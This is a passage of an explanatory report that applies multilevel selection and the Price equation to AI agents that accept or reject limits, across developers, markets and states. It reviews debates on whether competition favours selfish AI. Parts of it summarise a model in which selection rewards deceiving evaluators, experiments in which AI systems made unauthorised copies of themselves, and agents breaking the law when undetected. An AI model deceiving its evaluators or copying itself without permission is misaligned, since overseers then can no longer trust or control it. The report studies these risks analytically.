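# Multilevel selection and constrained AI agents: how competition among developers, markets and states favours or punishes restraint

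## What multilevel selection is and how AI developers, markets and states fit it

Multilevel selection is the theory in evolutionary biology that natural selection can act at several levels of organisation at once, such as among the animals in a herd and among herds, and that these levels may push the same trait in opposite directions. Biologists developed the theory to explain cooperation and self-sacrifice. Researchers have since applied it to firms and to the AI agents that firms run. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as writing code, placing orders or negotiating. The application matters most for agents that accept limits on what they do. An agent that will not mislead a customer may lose business to one that will, while a firm or country that insists on honest agents may do better or worse than its rivals.

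Multilevel selection theory rests on the fact that a trait can become less common within every group and still become more common overall. Chuang et al. (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, give an example with three groups of equal size. If each group starts with 100 members, of whom 75, 50 and 25 carry the trait, then 150 of the 300 members are carriers. Carriers do slightly worse than non-carriers in every group, so their share falls to 70%, 45% and 20%. But groups with more carriers grow faster, and the three end up with 450, 300 and 150 members. They now contain 315, 135 and 30 carriers, or 480 out of 900, so the overall share has risen from 50% to 53.3%. It rises because it is an average weighted by group size, and the weights have shifted towards the group where the trait is most common.

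The same researchers produced the effect in bacteria. They engineered two strains of *E. coli*. Producers made a molecule that leaked into the shared medium and switched on antibiotic resistance in any cell it reached, while nonproducers used the molecule without making it. Nonproducers grew faster in every mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. When the researchers pooled ten mixtures, the producers' overall share had risen by about ten percentage points on average. They then started new cultures from very few cells each, so that some were rich in producers by chance alone, let them grow, pooled them and repeated the process from the pool. Over several rounds, producers went from 10% of the population to more than 95%. The producers' advantage disappeared when cultures grew to their limit, because all of them then reached about the same size. The gain could last only if new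 groups with different proportions of the two strains kept forming.

### The conditions for selection, and what they mean for AI agents

The usual test for selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), he reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: variation (individuals differ), differential fitness (the variants survive and reproduce at different rates) and heredity (fitness is heritable, so parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same). By 1985 he described heredity more broadly, as a resemblance between offspring and parents, in a passage that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Evolution and Natural Selection*.

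Lewontin pointed out that these conditions allow inheritance through culture as well as genes, and do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The "individuals" may also be molecules, populations or species, which makes a theory of selection at several levels possible. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the conditions to car designs, which differ, borrow from earlier blueprints and sell in different numbers.

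The variation that matters here is in the limits AI agents accept. A constrained agent is an AI agent that gives up some profitable or useful actions because of safety, legal or ethical limits. An unconstrained agent has similar ability but lacks those limits. For example, a trading agent that never places fake orders to mislead other traders is constrained compared with an equally able one that does. The definition requires similar ability because a contest between a weak, careful agent and a strong, careless one would not isolate the effect of care.

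AI agents have no children, so heredity works through copies, successor models and imitations. A copy is exact and nearly instant. A successor inherits more loosely, because developers train an existing model further on new examples, train a new model on an old one's output, or average the weights of two models. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats all of these as inheritance in the population geneticist's sense. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew the resulting family trees for models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish them. One IBM base model had 146 recorded descendants in a tree spanning five generations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) adds that AI systems, unlike animals, can pass learned improvements to their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for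 self-designing AIs* (2026) models how descent would change if AI systems came to design their own successors, with a branching tree of programs in place of random mutation.

Imitation is the loosest kind of descent. Suppose a developer notices that customers like a rival's agents because they ask before spending money, and trains its own agents to ask. The trait has spread without anyone copying the rival's weights. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes institutions in the same way, with knowledge passing between organisations as well as from one generation to the next. Transmission means how faithfully a trait is passed on by any of these routes. It is probably nearly perfect for copies and poor for imitations, because imitators can see a rival's product but seldom its training.

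The fitness of an agent or group is its share of the next period's population divided by its present share. One can count the population in copies, compute, users or imitators. If one type of agent handles a tenth of a firm's tasks this year and a fifth next year, its fitness by that count is two. Harré proposes similar measures, including deployment rates, allocated computing power and user adoption, and distinguishes fitness from performance. A mediocre department with good connections can have higher fitness than an excellent one whose organisation gives its methods no chance to spread. Developers, consumers and regulators decide fitness because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes, they determine which models people use, ban or copy.

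A trait can spread because it happens to accompany something else that causes success. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, illustrates this with a toy devised by the philosopher Elliott Sober. A box holds large white marbles and small grey ones, and a divider inside has holes that let only the small ones through. Turning the box for long enough separates the colours, although only size determines which marbles pass. Constrained agents could gain share in the same way if the firms that run them also happened to own more computers. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems meet the conditions for selection; *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), for example, denies that heritable variation is naturally present in them.

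### Group selection from Darwin to the present

Darwin noted in 1871 that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children, so such courage should disappear. But he argued that a tribe with many such men would defeat most other tribes, "and this would be natural selection", as Okasha quotes him. The idea attracted only brief attention until 1962, when the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding so that the group does not exhaust its food.

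Lewontin compared the difficulty with that proposal to the one facing depositors in a shaky bank. Each depositor does best to withdraw at once, but if they all do, the bank fails and they all lose. Restraint of this kind benefits everybody, but anyone can gain by abandoning it. Selection within the population therefore cannot maintain it, and Wynne-Edwards's side concluded that selection between populations must.

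John Maynard Smith in 1964 and George Williams in 1966 attacked the conclusion. Williams argued that many supposed sacrifices serve the individual. Old age and death, for example, follow from selection for early reproduction. Others, such as alarm calls, help relatives who carry the same genes, an explanation that W. D. Hamilton had worked out and that biologists call kin selection. Williams also denied that animals regulate their own numbers, since those numbers often crash. Lewontin added that whole populations die out and found new ones far more slowly than individuals die and breed, and that a single selfish mutant or immigrant can start the decay of a restrained population from inside.

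He did accept two cases as well documented, and one of them concerns restraint. The myxoma virus, introduced to Australia to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. Years later, virus taken from the wild was milder, even in laboratory rabbits with no acquired resistance. Each rabbit in effect houses one group of viruses. Mosquitoes carry the virus but do not bite dead rabbits, so a group that killed its host quickly died with the rabbit before it could spread. Mildness gave viruses no advantage over others in the same rabbit. The objection about speed does not apply here because whole groups of virus died out very often, one with every rabbit killed.

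Group selection regained support through mathematics. In 1970 George Price published the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into parts due to selection and to imperfect transmission. It can also separate selection within groups from selection between them. Hamilton's followers could derive kin selection from the same equation, so it strengthened the case for both kin selection and group selection. David Sloan Wilson argued for group selection from 1975, and in 1994 he and Sober set out the modern version, in which groups count as units of selection whenever they differ in what they contribute to the next generation.

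Many biologists now regard kin selection and multilevel selection as two ways of calculating the same total. Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha judged in 2014 that most specialists appear to accept this, and Prosocial World (2017), an organisation on Wilson's side of the argument, quotes them approvingly. The dispute has nevertheless continued. After Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in 2010 that kin selection explained too little, 137 biologists signed a reply in *Nature* rejecting their case. Krupp has a different reservation, which is that two methods may give the same total but imply different causes. He thinks that for any given trait, the causes operate at only one level. This reservation also applies to AI, because the equivalence allows analysts to calculate the total by developer or by state but does not show that developers or states caused the result.

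Human groups, unlike rabbits, can also undergo cultural group selection, in which a practice spreads because people copy a more successful group, and the less successful group need not die. This weakens the objection about speed, since a firm can copy a rival's policy long before either goes bankrupt. But copying can also erase the differences between groups that selection depends on. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) shows this in a simulation of people who learn from one another whether to use AI to complement their work or to substitute for it. Complementary use is worse for the individual but benefits the group. When there were no groups, substitution took over. Complementary use spread only when people learned almost entirely from their own group, above 0.9 on a scale where 0 means that everyone learns from everyone and 1 means that nobody learns from outsiders.

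### Agents, firms and states

Harré describes an economy as nested groups, with employees inside teams, teams inside divisions, divisions inside corporations, and corporations inside industries and systems of regulation. Three levels are enough for analysing AI agents. At each level, a group is the set of agents that tend to succeed or fail together.

| What competes | Inside what | How shares change |
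|---|---|---|
| Agents | One developer, or one firm that deploys agents | The firm runs more copies of some agents and retires others |
| Firms | A market or a legal jurisdiction | Customers and investors move, firms fail, rivals copy |
| States | The world | Computing power, industry and users move, other governments copy |

Within-group selection is change in a trait that occurs because some members of a group do better than others in the same group. Between-group selection is change that occurs because some groups grow, survive or attract imitators more than others. Which label applies depends on how the group is defined. Suppose a careful firm drives a careless competitor out of business in the same country. Someone studying firms would correctly call this selection between groups, and someone studying states would correctly call it selection within a group. If a second country, full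 of careless firms, then outgrows the first, restraint has won in the competition between firms but lost in the competition between states. Anyone who claims that "group selection favours restraint" therefore has to specify the level, because the claim is true of firms and false of states in this example.

The levels of selection can also overlap. A bank may run agents from several developers, and when it drops one developer's agents, it selects among the agents within the bank and between developers at once.

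Which levels of selection reward selfishness and which reward restraint varies from case to case. In the other case that Lewontin accepted, a gene in house mice called *t*, one level promotes the gene and two oppose it, all with roughly equal force. In males with one copy of the gene, about 85% of the effective sperm carry it, so selection among sperm spreads it fast. Males with two copies are sterile, so selection among mice removes it. Mouse groups are small, with one or two males doing most of the breeding, and a group whose only males are sterile dies out, which removes more copies. The pattern could be reversed for a constraint on AI agents, which might succeed inside a firm because customers like it, but lose in competition between states.

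### Two meanings of group fitness

"The fitter group" can mean two things. Krupp explains Okasha's 2006 distinction between two kinds of collective fitness. The first is the average success of a group's members in producing new members, and the second is the group's success in producing new groups. A developer that triples its number of running agents while nobody founds a company like it is fit only in the first sense. A developer that stays small while its former staff start five companies with the same rules is fit in the second.

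The rest of this report uses group fitness in the first sense and counts imitators' agents among the descendants of the group they copied. The second sense, which counts daughter groups, suits species and bacterial colonies because they divide or branch often enough to count. States hardly ever produce new states, and there are few large AI developers, so counting their daughter groups would leave almost nothing to measure. By contrast, a state's share of the world's agents, computing power or users can change within a year.

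In multilevel selection, a trait is costly if its carriers do worse than other members of their own group, even if they do well in absolute terms. For example, if a constrained agent doubles its number of copies while the unconstrained agents in the same firm triple theirs, the constraint counts as costly. The theory also doesn't imply that a constraint benefits the group. A pointless rule burdens both the agent and the firm, and a useful one may help others more than the firm itself.

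The question is therefore open at every level. In a population of constrained and unconstrained agents divided among firms and states, does the constrained share rise or fall over a stated period, and how much of the change comes from selection within the named groups rather than between them?

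## Checking that selection acts on AI systems at all

The share of constrained agents in a population can fall without any selection. If every developer relaxes the same rule in the same week, the share falls even though no agent has outcompeted another. Anyone judging a real case therefore has to find out whether agents with a given trait spread more than agents without it, and who decides which agents spread. Those people may want restraint but be unable to bear the losses it brings.

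### The argument that competition favours selfish agents

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known case that selection threatens restraint in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. One premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between militaries weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which designs survive. The other is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, he argues, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

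To support the premise about natural selection, Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. He expects many different agents rather than a single dominant one, since armies, companies and private users want different things. Agents will also differ in how well they spread, and he points out that the traits that help them spread need not be good ones. An agent can win users by being useful or by only appearing useful. A firm is also more likely to keep an agent that is hard to remove from its daily operations than one that is easy to switch off.

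His argument about rules bears most directly on constrained agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents may behave alike nearly all the time, but only the second can break the law when doing so would be profitable and go undetected, so on average it should do better. This holds as long as nobody treats the two agents differently. If customers, insurers or regulators can tell which agent has which rule, the looser rule may lose more business than it brings in.

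Hendrycks also argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models, trained on internet text, picked up abilities their developers had not planned. Each step improved performance and made the systems harder to understand. This trade-off is real, but it is weak evidence that competition works against constraints, because developers may have chosen the newer systems only for being far more capable.

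Hendrycks asks whether the causes of altruism among animals would also protect people from AI systems. Reciprocity is worthwhile only while each side has something to offer, and he expects people to have little that far more capable AI systems need. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour one another, since they resemble each other much more than they resemble us. Group selection would favour mixed groups of people and AI systems only if the people added something. Otherwise groups of AI systems alone would do better, and competition between groups would make them more hostile to outsiders. Hendrycks also would not rely on clever agents discovering morality, because moral truths would have to exist, be good for humans and motivate the agents that knew them. On his account, a developer who counts on any of these to keep its agents kind will lose to one that does not try to keep them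 kind. He puts more hope in deliberate measures, such as training incentives, something like a built-in conscience, and institutions.

His discussion of group selection omits the groups that exist now. A developer's staff and agents already succeed or fail together, and the people in that group control the computers. Whether such a group gains by restraining its agents is a separate question from whether superhuman AI systems would keep humans as partners.

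### Domesticated and feral AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions are only a minimum, and that Hendrycks's conclusion requires more. Dog breeding meets them too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating.

Boudry and Friederich measure how Darwinian a process is with a framework that Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. It compares evolving populations on several dimensions, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in design have small effects on fitness, and whether success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Populations that score high on all of them are textbook cases of natural selection. Empires are a marginal case, since some outgrow others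 but they have no clear births. The framework applies to AI roughly as follows.

| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and sex | Mostly deliberate redesign |
| Size of changes | Small | Often a wholesale replacement |
| Descent | From one or two parents | Tangled, with much borrowing between firms |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

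Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the role of intelligent selectors. They compare AI systems to domesticated animals, which biologists usually define as animals whose reproduction people control. House cats are only partly domesticated under this definition, because most choose their own mates. AI systems meet it, because developers decide which systems to build, release and discard. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power, they would have "gone feral", and the two philosophers would then share Hendrycks's fears.

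Their argument shows that selection doesn't necessarily favour selfishness. It does not show that restraint is safe, and they don't claim that it does. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI systems while controlling every step. Constrained agents bred under such control are still subject to selection, and the breeder's aims set its direction.

### The exchange in PNAS

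*Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *PNAS* in April 2026, warns about AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. It contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. An early example of the ecosystem kind is Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Such worlds have produced parasites, and parasites of parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

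The distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI, but the researchers who proposed it find breeding less reassuring. They object that farmers select for the colour of fur or the taste of milk, which has no effect on whether the farmer stays in control, while developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which does. Boudry quotes this objection in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and replies that chess computers far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas many current agents can run code and copy files.

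Another objection is that nobody has central control. When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and alter it. A firm may select for docility, and a platform that later adopts the model may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type. He accepts that some will breed for harmful traits, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes the harm to human intentions rather than to blind evolution. He thereby concedes most of what matters for restraint, because if many platforms want engagement and few want limits, the share of constrained systems falls under either description.

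The two sides also interpret current research differently, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves and a program keeps those that do well on tests. The *PNAS* paper treats this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry notes that human designers chose the tests, so people still decide which agents leave descendants.

Boudry recounts in *What Does AI Want?* that he then sent the journal a shorter version of his case, which appeared as a commentary in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but thought the authors had overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders must judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that usefulness and controllability are in tension. They also cite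 experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer.

They acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution. This copying shows that one requirement for a feral population can be met, but such a population would also need inherited differences and many generations in which some variants outdo others. Their remaining argument is that regulators should act on the worst case as a precaution, since the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. That is a reason to prevent ecological evolution, but it would be just as strong if nobody had observed selection among AI systems.

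### When the breeders must compete

A dog breeder can keep an unprofitable breed out of affection, but a firm that keeps developing an unprofitable kind of AI agent may go out of business. Suppose five firms develop constrained agents and five develop unconstrained ones. All ten start with equal market shares and never change their policies. If the firms with constrained agents grow by 10% a year and the others by 20%, the constrained share falls from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Customers and investors have selected against restraint by moving their money, perhaps considering only price, even though no developer has.

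Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results no firm intended, but they deny that it has to erode safety, citing aviation and nuclear energy as precedents. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy is now among the safest energy sources per unit generated, although critics once predicted that competing suppliers would cut corners on reactors.

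These precedents show that selection among firms can favour restraint if customers want safety, regulators enforce standards or courts make firms pay for harm. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that these forces may be harder to apply to AI. It has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, as they can with a reactor, and developers often can't explain why a system behaves as it does. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders have always worked in partial ignorance, and that people who knew nothing of genetics sometimes bred poisonous crops, including potatoes.

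Boudry and Friederich use the example of potatoes to show that ignorance does not make selection blind. The example also shows that controlling reproduction is not enough to protect a trait, because a breeder who chooses plants for one quality can change another without noticing.

### A market that selected for wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced a case of this kind with AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each round every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem, multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt,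 and a new one took its place. To create the newcomer's prompt, the same model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, under instructions to introduce variation.

In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, errors cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit, so an agent lost money on any answer longer than 100 tokens. The agents did not know these rules, received no feedback and had no memory, which rules out strategy on their part. In a third condition there was no selection. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

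| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

A trend alone is weak evidence of selection, because accuracy also rose in the condition without selection, by 29 percentage points, about half the rise in the market with fines. The change was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but it suggests that the model tends to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. That would be a bias in transmission, which an observer who saw only the market with fines would have mistaken for selection. The comparison is not exact, because the market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average, so rewriting had fewer chances to change the prompts there.

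Final accuracy in the market with fines was still significantly higher than without selection, though token use was not. In the market that charged for tokens, both accuracy and token use ended significantly lower. The fall in accuracy is the most convincing evidence of selection, because it went against the apparent bias of the rewriting. Selection in that market was also severe. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. Late prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

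Charging for tokens in that market favoured agents that skipped their working, which lowered accuracy even though nobody penalised accuracy. The model makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its working, so accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. A population can therefore lose a trait that nobody penalises if the trait tends to accompany something that costs money.

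Restraint could disappear in the same way. An agent that checks whether an action is lawful, or asks before it spends a customer's money, uses extra tokens and time. A firm that keeps its cheapest and fastest agents might eliminate these checks without deciding to. The correlation could also favour restraint, if customers pay for reliability and careful agents happen to be reliable. An analyst has to measure which effect occurs in a given market.

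The experiment also tests the domestication argument. The experimenters' rules governed all reproduction, so the agents were domesticated in the technical sense, yet the market still filled up with useless ones. But the buyer never checked an answer, and Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor agents to do worse where buyers verify the work. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents neither traded nor communicated. It also had no groups, so it can't compare levels of selection, as other experiments with language models do.

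### When AI systems design their successors

In the cases so far, people set the terms on which agents reproduce and direct much of the design. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris considers what happens if AI systems take over the design and people keep only the power to choose. Each program has some probability of proposing each possible successor, and these probabilities depend on the program alone. Its fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. If y(t) lists how abundant each program is in generation t, F holds the fitness values and Q the design probabilities, then

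y(t + 1) = Q F y(t).

People set F, which determines which branches of the family tree grow, but they have no control over Q, which determines what new programs appear on those branches.

Immediate success is a poor guide to the outcome in this model. Suppose that one program has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, and another has a fitness of 1.5 and so do all its descendants. After one generation the first line is twice as large as the second. After three it has been overtaken, by 3.375 to 3, and it never recovers. Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness among a program's descendants:

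g = lim (f₀ × f₁ × … × fₛ₋₁)^(1/s) as s → ∞,

where fₜ is the average fitness of the descendants t generations on. A constraint that costs an agent some users today could still spread if constrained agents design better successors. The reverse is equally possible, so a comparison over one product cycle may point the wrong way.

Fitness need not rise in the model, since each program might design a slightly worse one. Harris proves that it approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which goes on copying itself unchanged. Locked copies preserve the fitness the population has already reached. Even then, high average fitness doesn't ensure safety if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

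Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the system's evaluators, and that programs inherit the two independently. Under the same assumptions, total fitness can reach its maximum only if both parts do, so selection maximises deception along with capability.

This result bears on an objection from Boudry and Friederich, who thought it nearly circular to argue that selfish agents would deceive their breeders, because the agents would have to be selfish already. In Harris's model, the agents need only an inherited tendency that happens to earn better ratings. But the model leaves out Boudry's premise that developers notice deception and retrain against it. If developers do so reliably, deception lowers fitness and selection removes it. Resolving the dispute therefore requires knowing how often evaluators catch deception.

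Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling evaluators, though programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. The token charge in Pilgrim's market was objective, yet accuracy collapsed under it. The model also assumes that AI systems don't communicate and that separate lines don't merge, although developers already merge models.

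### A checklist for real cases

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators examine whether an AI deployment contains a working evolutionary loop. Regulators would check whether agents can create new instances, what persists from one version to the next, how versions come to differ, what pressures act on them, and which outside tools and systems the agents can reach. Rana and Singh also propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. These records would help answer most of the questions below. A case counts as selection on restraint if the answers to questions 2 to 4 are yes, even when people make every choice.

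1. Which agents make up the population, over what period, and does the count use copies, computing power, users or imitators?
2. Does the population contain both constrained and unconstrained agents of similar ability?
3. Do successors or imitators tend to keep the constraint, or the lack of it?
4. Did one type gain share because of the constraint, or because of something that regularly accompanies it, such as lower cost?
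5. How much would the constrained share have changed anyway, because developers rewrote the rules of agents they already had?
6. Who chose which agents to keep, what could they observe, and could they have stayed in business if they had chosen differently?

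## Splitting a change into within-group and between-group selection

When selection acts on restraint, an analyst can use the Price equation to calculate how much of the change happened at each level. This requires data on the population in two successive periods and a record of which later agents descend from which earlier ones. The analyst applies the equation first to the whole population and then again within each group.

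### The equation for one population

Let z be 1 for a constrained agent and 0 for an unconstrained one, so the average of z, written z̄, is the share of agents that are constrained. Let w, which biologists call fitness, be the number of successors an agent has in the next period, and let w̄ be the average of w. The agent's share of the population is then multiplied by w/w̄. Let Δz be the average z of an agent's successors minus the agent's own z. It is zero if all successors keep the agent's trait, and −0.05 for a constrained agent if one in twenty of its successors loses the constraint.

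The new constrained share is the average z of all the successors. Agents with more successors count for more in it, so

z̄′ = E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄,

where E means the average over the present population. Multiplying by w̄ and subtracting w̄z̄ from both sides gives

w̄Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄] + E(wΔz).

The bracket is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. The Price equation is therefore

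w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The covariance term measures selection. It is positive if constrained agents have more successors on average than unconstrained ones, and negative if they have fewer. The second term is usually called transmission, but Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, points out that it covers every cause of change other than selection. It would include a developer relaxing a rule or a model losing a habit in retraining. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives the same equation in its review of biological evolution, where the second term measures the effect of mutation.

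### Two jurisdictions

Suppose that jurisdictions A and B hold 100 agents each. In A 80% of the agents are constrained, and in B 20%. Foreign customers prefer to buy from places where most agents are honest, so all agents in a jurisdiction do better as its constrained share, p, rises. But a constrained agent loses some business to its unconstrained neighbours. An agent's fitness is

w = 0.7 + p − 0.2z,

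and successors always keep the trait.

| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, unconstrained agents now | 80, 20 | 20, 80 | 100, 100 |
| Fitness of each type | 1.3, 1.5 | 0.7, 0.9 | 1.18, 1.02 |
| Constrained, unconstrained agents next period | 104, 30 | 14, 72 | 118, 102 |
| Constrained share, now and next period | 80%, 77.6% | 20%, 16.3% | 50%, 53.6% |

Constrained agents lose ground in both jurisdictions and gain ground overall, because A grows by 34% while B shrinks by 14%.

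To measure the two effects, treat each jurisdiction as if it were one large agent. Its trait is its constrained share p, and its fitness W is the average fitness of its members. The Price equation for jurisdictions is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, p) + E(WΔp),

where each jurisdiction counts in proportion to its size. *The Price equation program* (2018) interprets the two terms as selection between groups and selection within them. The second term can also contain transmission, however. The change in a group's share, Δp, is a change in an average, so the Price equation applies to it as well:

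WΔp = Cov_within(w, z) + E_within(wΔz).

Substituting this into the line for jurisdictions gives the two-level form:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, p) + E[Cov_within(w, z)] + E(wΔz).

In words, mean fitness times the change in the constrained share equals the between-group covariance, plus the average within-group covariance, plus transmission.

In the example, average fitness is 1.34 in A and 0.86 in B, 0.24 above and below the mean of 1.1. The shares of constrained agents are 0.3 above and below their mean, so the between-group covariance is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. Within each jurisdiction, constrained agents are 0.2 less fit than the others, so the covariance is −0.2 × p(1 − p) = −0.032. The transmission term is zero. Dividing the sum of the terms, 0.040, by mean fitness gives a rise of 3.6 percentage points in the constrained share. Between-group selection adds 6.5 points and within-group selection removes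 2.9.

Imperfect transmission could cancel this gain. If 5% of the constrained agents' successors lost the constraint, the overall rise would shrink to about one point. If more than about 7% lost it, the share would fall even though selection still favoured constraint.

*Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* applies the same split to simulated altruists that form colonies, dividing selection into a component within colonies and a component among them. The within-colony component tended to be negative.

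### Agents, firms and states

The substitution can continue for as many levels as the population has. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, notes that the mathematics extends to any number of them, and Harré has written a version for firms that use AI. For agents inside firms inside states,

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(states) + E[Cov(firms within a state)] + E[Cov(agents within a firm)] + E(wΔz).

Each covariance is between average fitness and constrained share at its own level.

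Suppose that each jurisdiction in the example has two firms with 50 agents each. In A, one firm's agents are all constrained and 60% of the other's are. In B the figures are 40% and zero. Fitness still depends on the jurisdiction's constrained share, as before. The terms are now:

| Level | Term |
|---|---|
| Between states | +0.072 |
| Between firms in the same state | −0.008 |
| Between agents in the same firm | −0.024 |

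The more constrained firm in each state grows more slowly than its local rival, because foreign customers reward the whole state for its restraint. An analyst who ignored the states and compared all four firms would find a between-firm covariance of +0.064, and might wrongly advise a firm in either state to constrain its agents to grow faster. When an analysis leaves out a level, that level's effect is counted in the level below, where it can change the sign of the covariance.

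### The rule that constraint spreads when bF exceeds c

Price came to think his equation less useful than he had hoped. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he told Hamilton in 1973 that the equation did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. The figure of 0.072 has this problem because it combines the effect of restraint on fitness with how constrained agents happen to be spread across jurisdictions.

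An assumption about fitness separates the two. Suppose that

w = a + bp − cz,

where a is a baseline, b is the group benefit (the fitness every member gains as the constrained share of its group rises from 0 to 1) and c is the private cost (the fitness an agent loses by being constrained, compared with an unconstrained agent in the same group). In the example a is 0.7, b is 1 and c is 0.2.

A group's average fitness is then a + (b − c)p. If V_B is the variance of p between groups, the between-group covariance is (b − c)V_B. If V_W is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of the trait inside groups, the within-group covariance is −cV_W. The two variances add up to the total variance V. With perfect transmission,

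w̄Δz̄ = (b − c)V_B − cV_W = bV_B − cV = (bF − c)V,

where F = V_B/V. This ratio is the group separation, the share of all variation in the trait that lies between groups. Since V is positive whenever both types exist, the constrained share rises if

bF > c.

In the example, V_B is 0.09, V_W is 0.16 and V is 0.25, so F is 0.36. The product bF is also 0.36, which exceeds the cost of 0.2.

Since 80 of the 100 constrained agents are in A and 20 in B, the average constrained agent is in a jurisdiction where 68% of agents are constrained. For the average unconstrained agent, the figure is 32%. F is also the difference between these two shares, 0.36. Constrained agents therefore receive 0.36 more fitness from their surroundings than unconstrained agents do, and lose 0.2 by being constrained.

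Now let the constrained shares be 60% in A and 40% in B, with everything else the same. Half of all agents are still constrained. But constrained agents are now in countries where, on average, 52% of agents are constrained, against 48% for unconstrained agents, so F falls to 0.04. The between-group term shrinks to +0.008, the within-group term grows in magnitude to −0.048, and the constrained share drops by 3.6 points to 46.4%. In the previous case, the share rose by the same amount with identical agents and customers. To predict whether restraint will spread, an analyst therefore needs to know how much countries differ in their constrained shares, as well as how much restraint benefits a country.

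### Why the gain runs out

The first case, with shares of 80% and 20%, favours constraint only for a while. Applying the same fitness formula period after period gives these results:

| Period | Constrained in A | Constrained in B | A's share of all agents | F | Constrained overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 0.36 | 50.0% |
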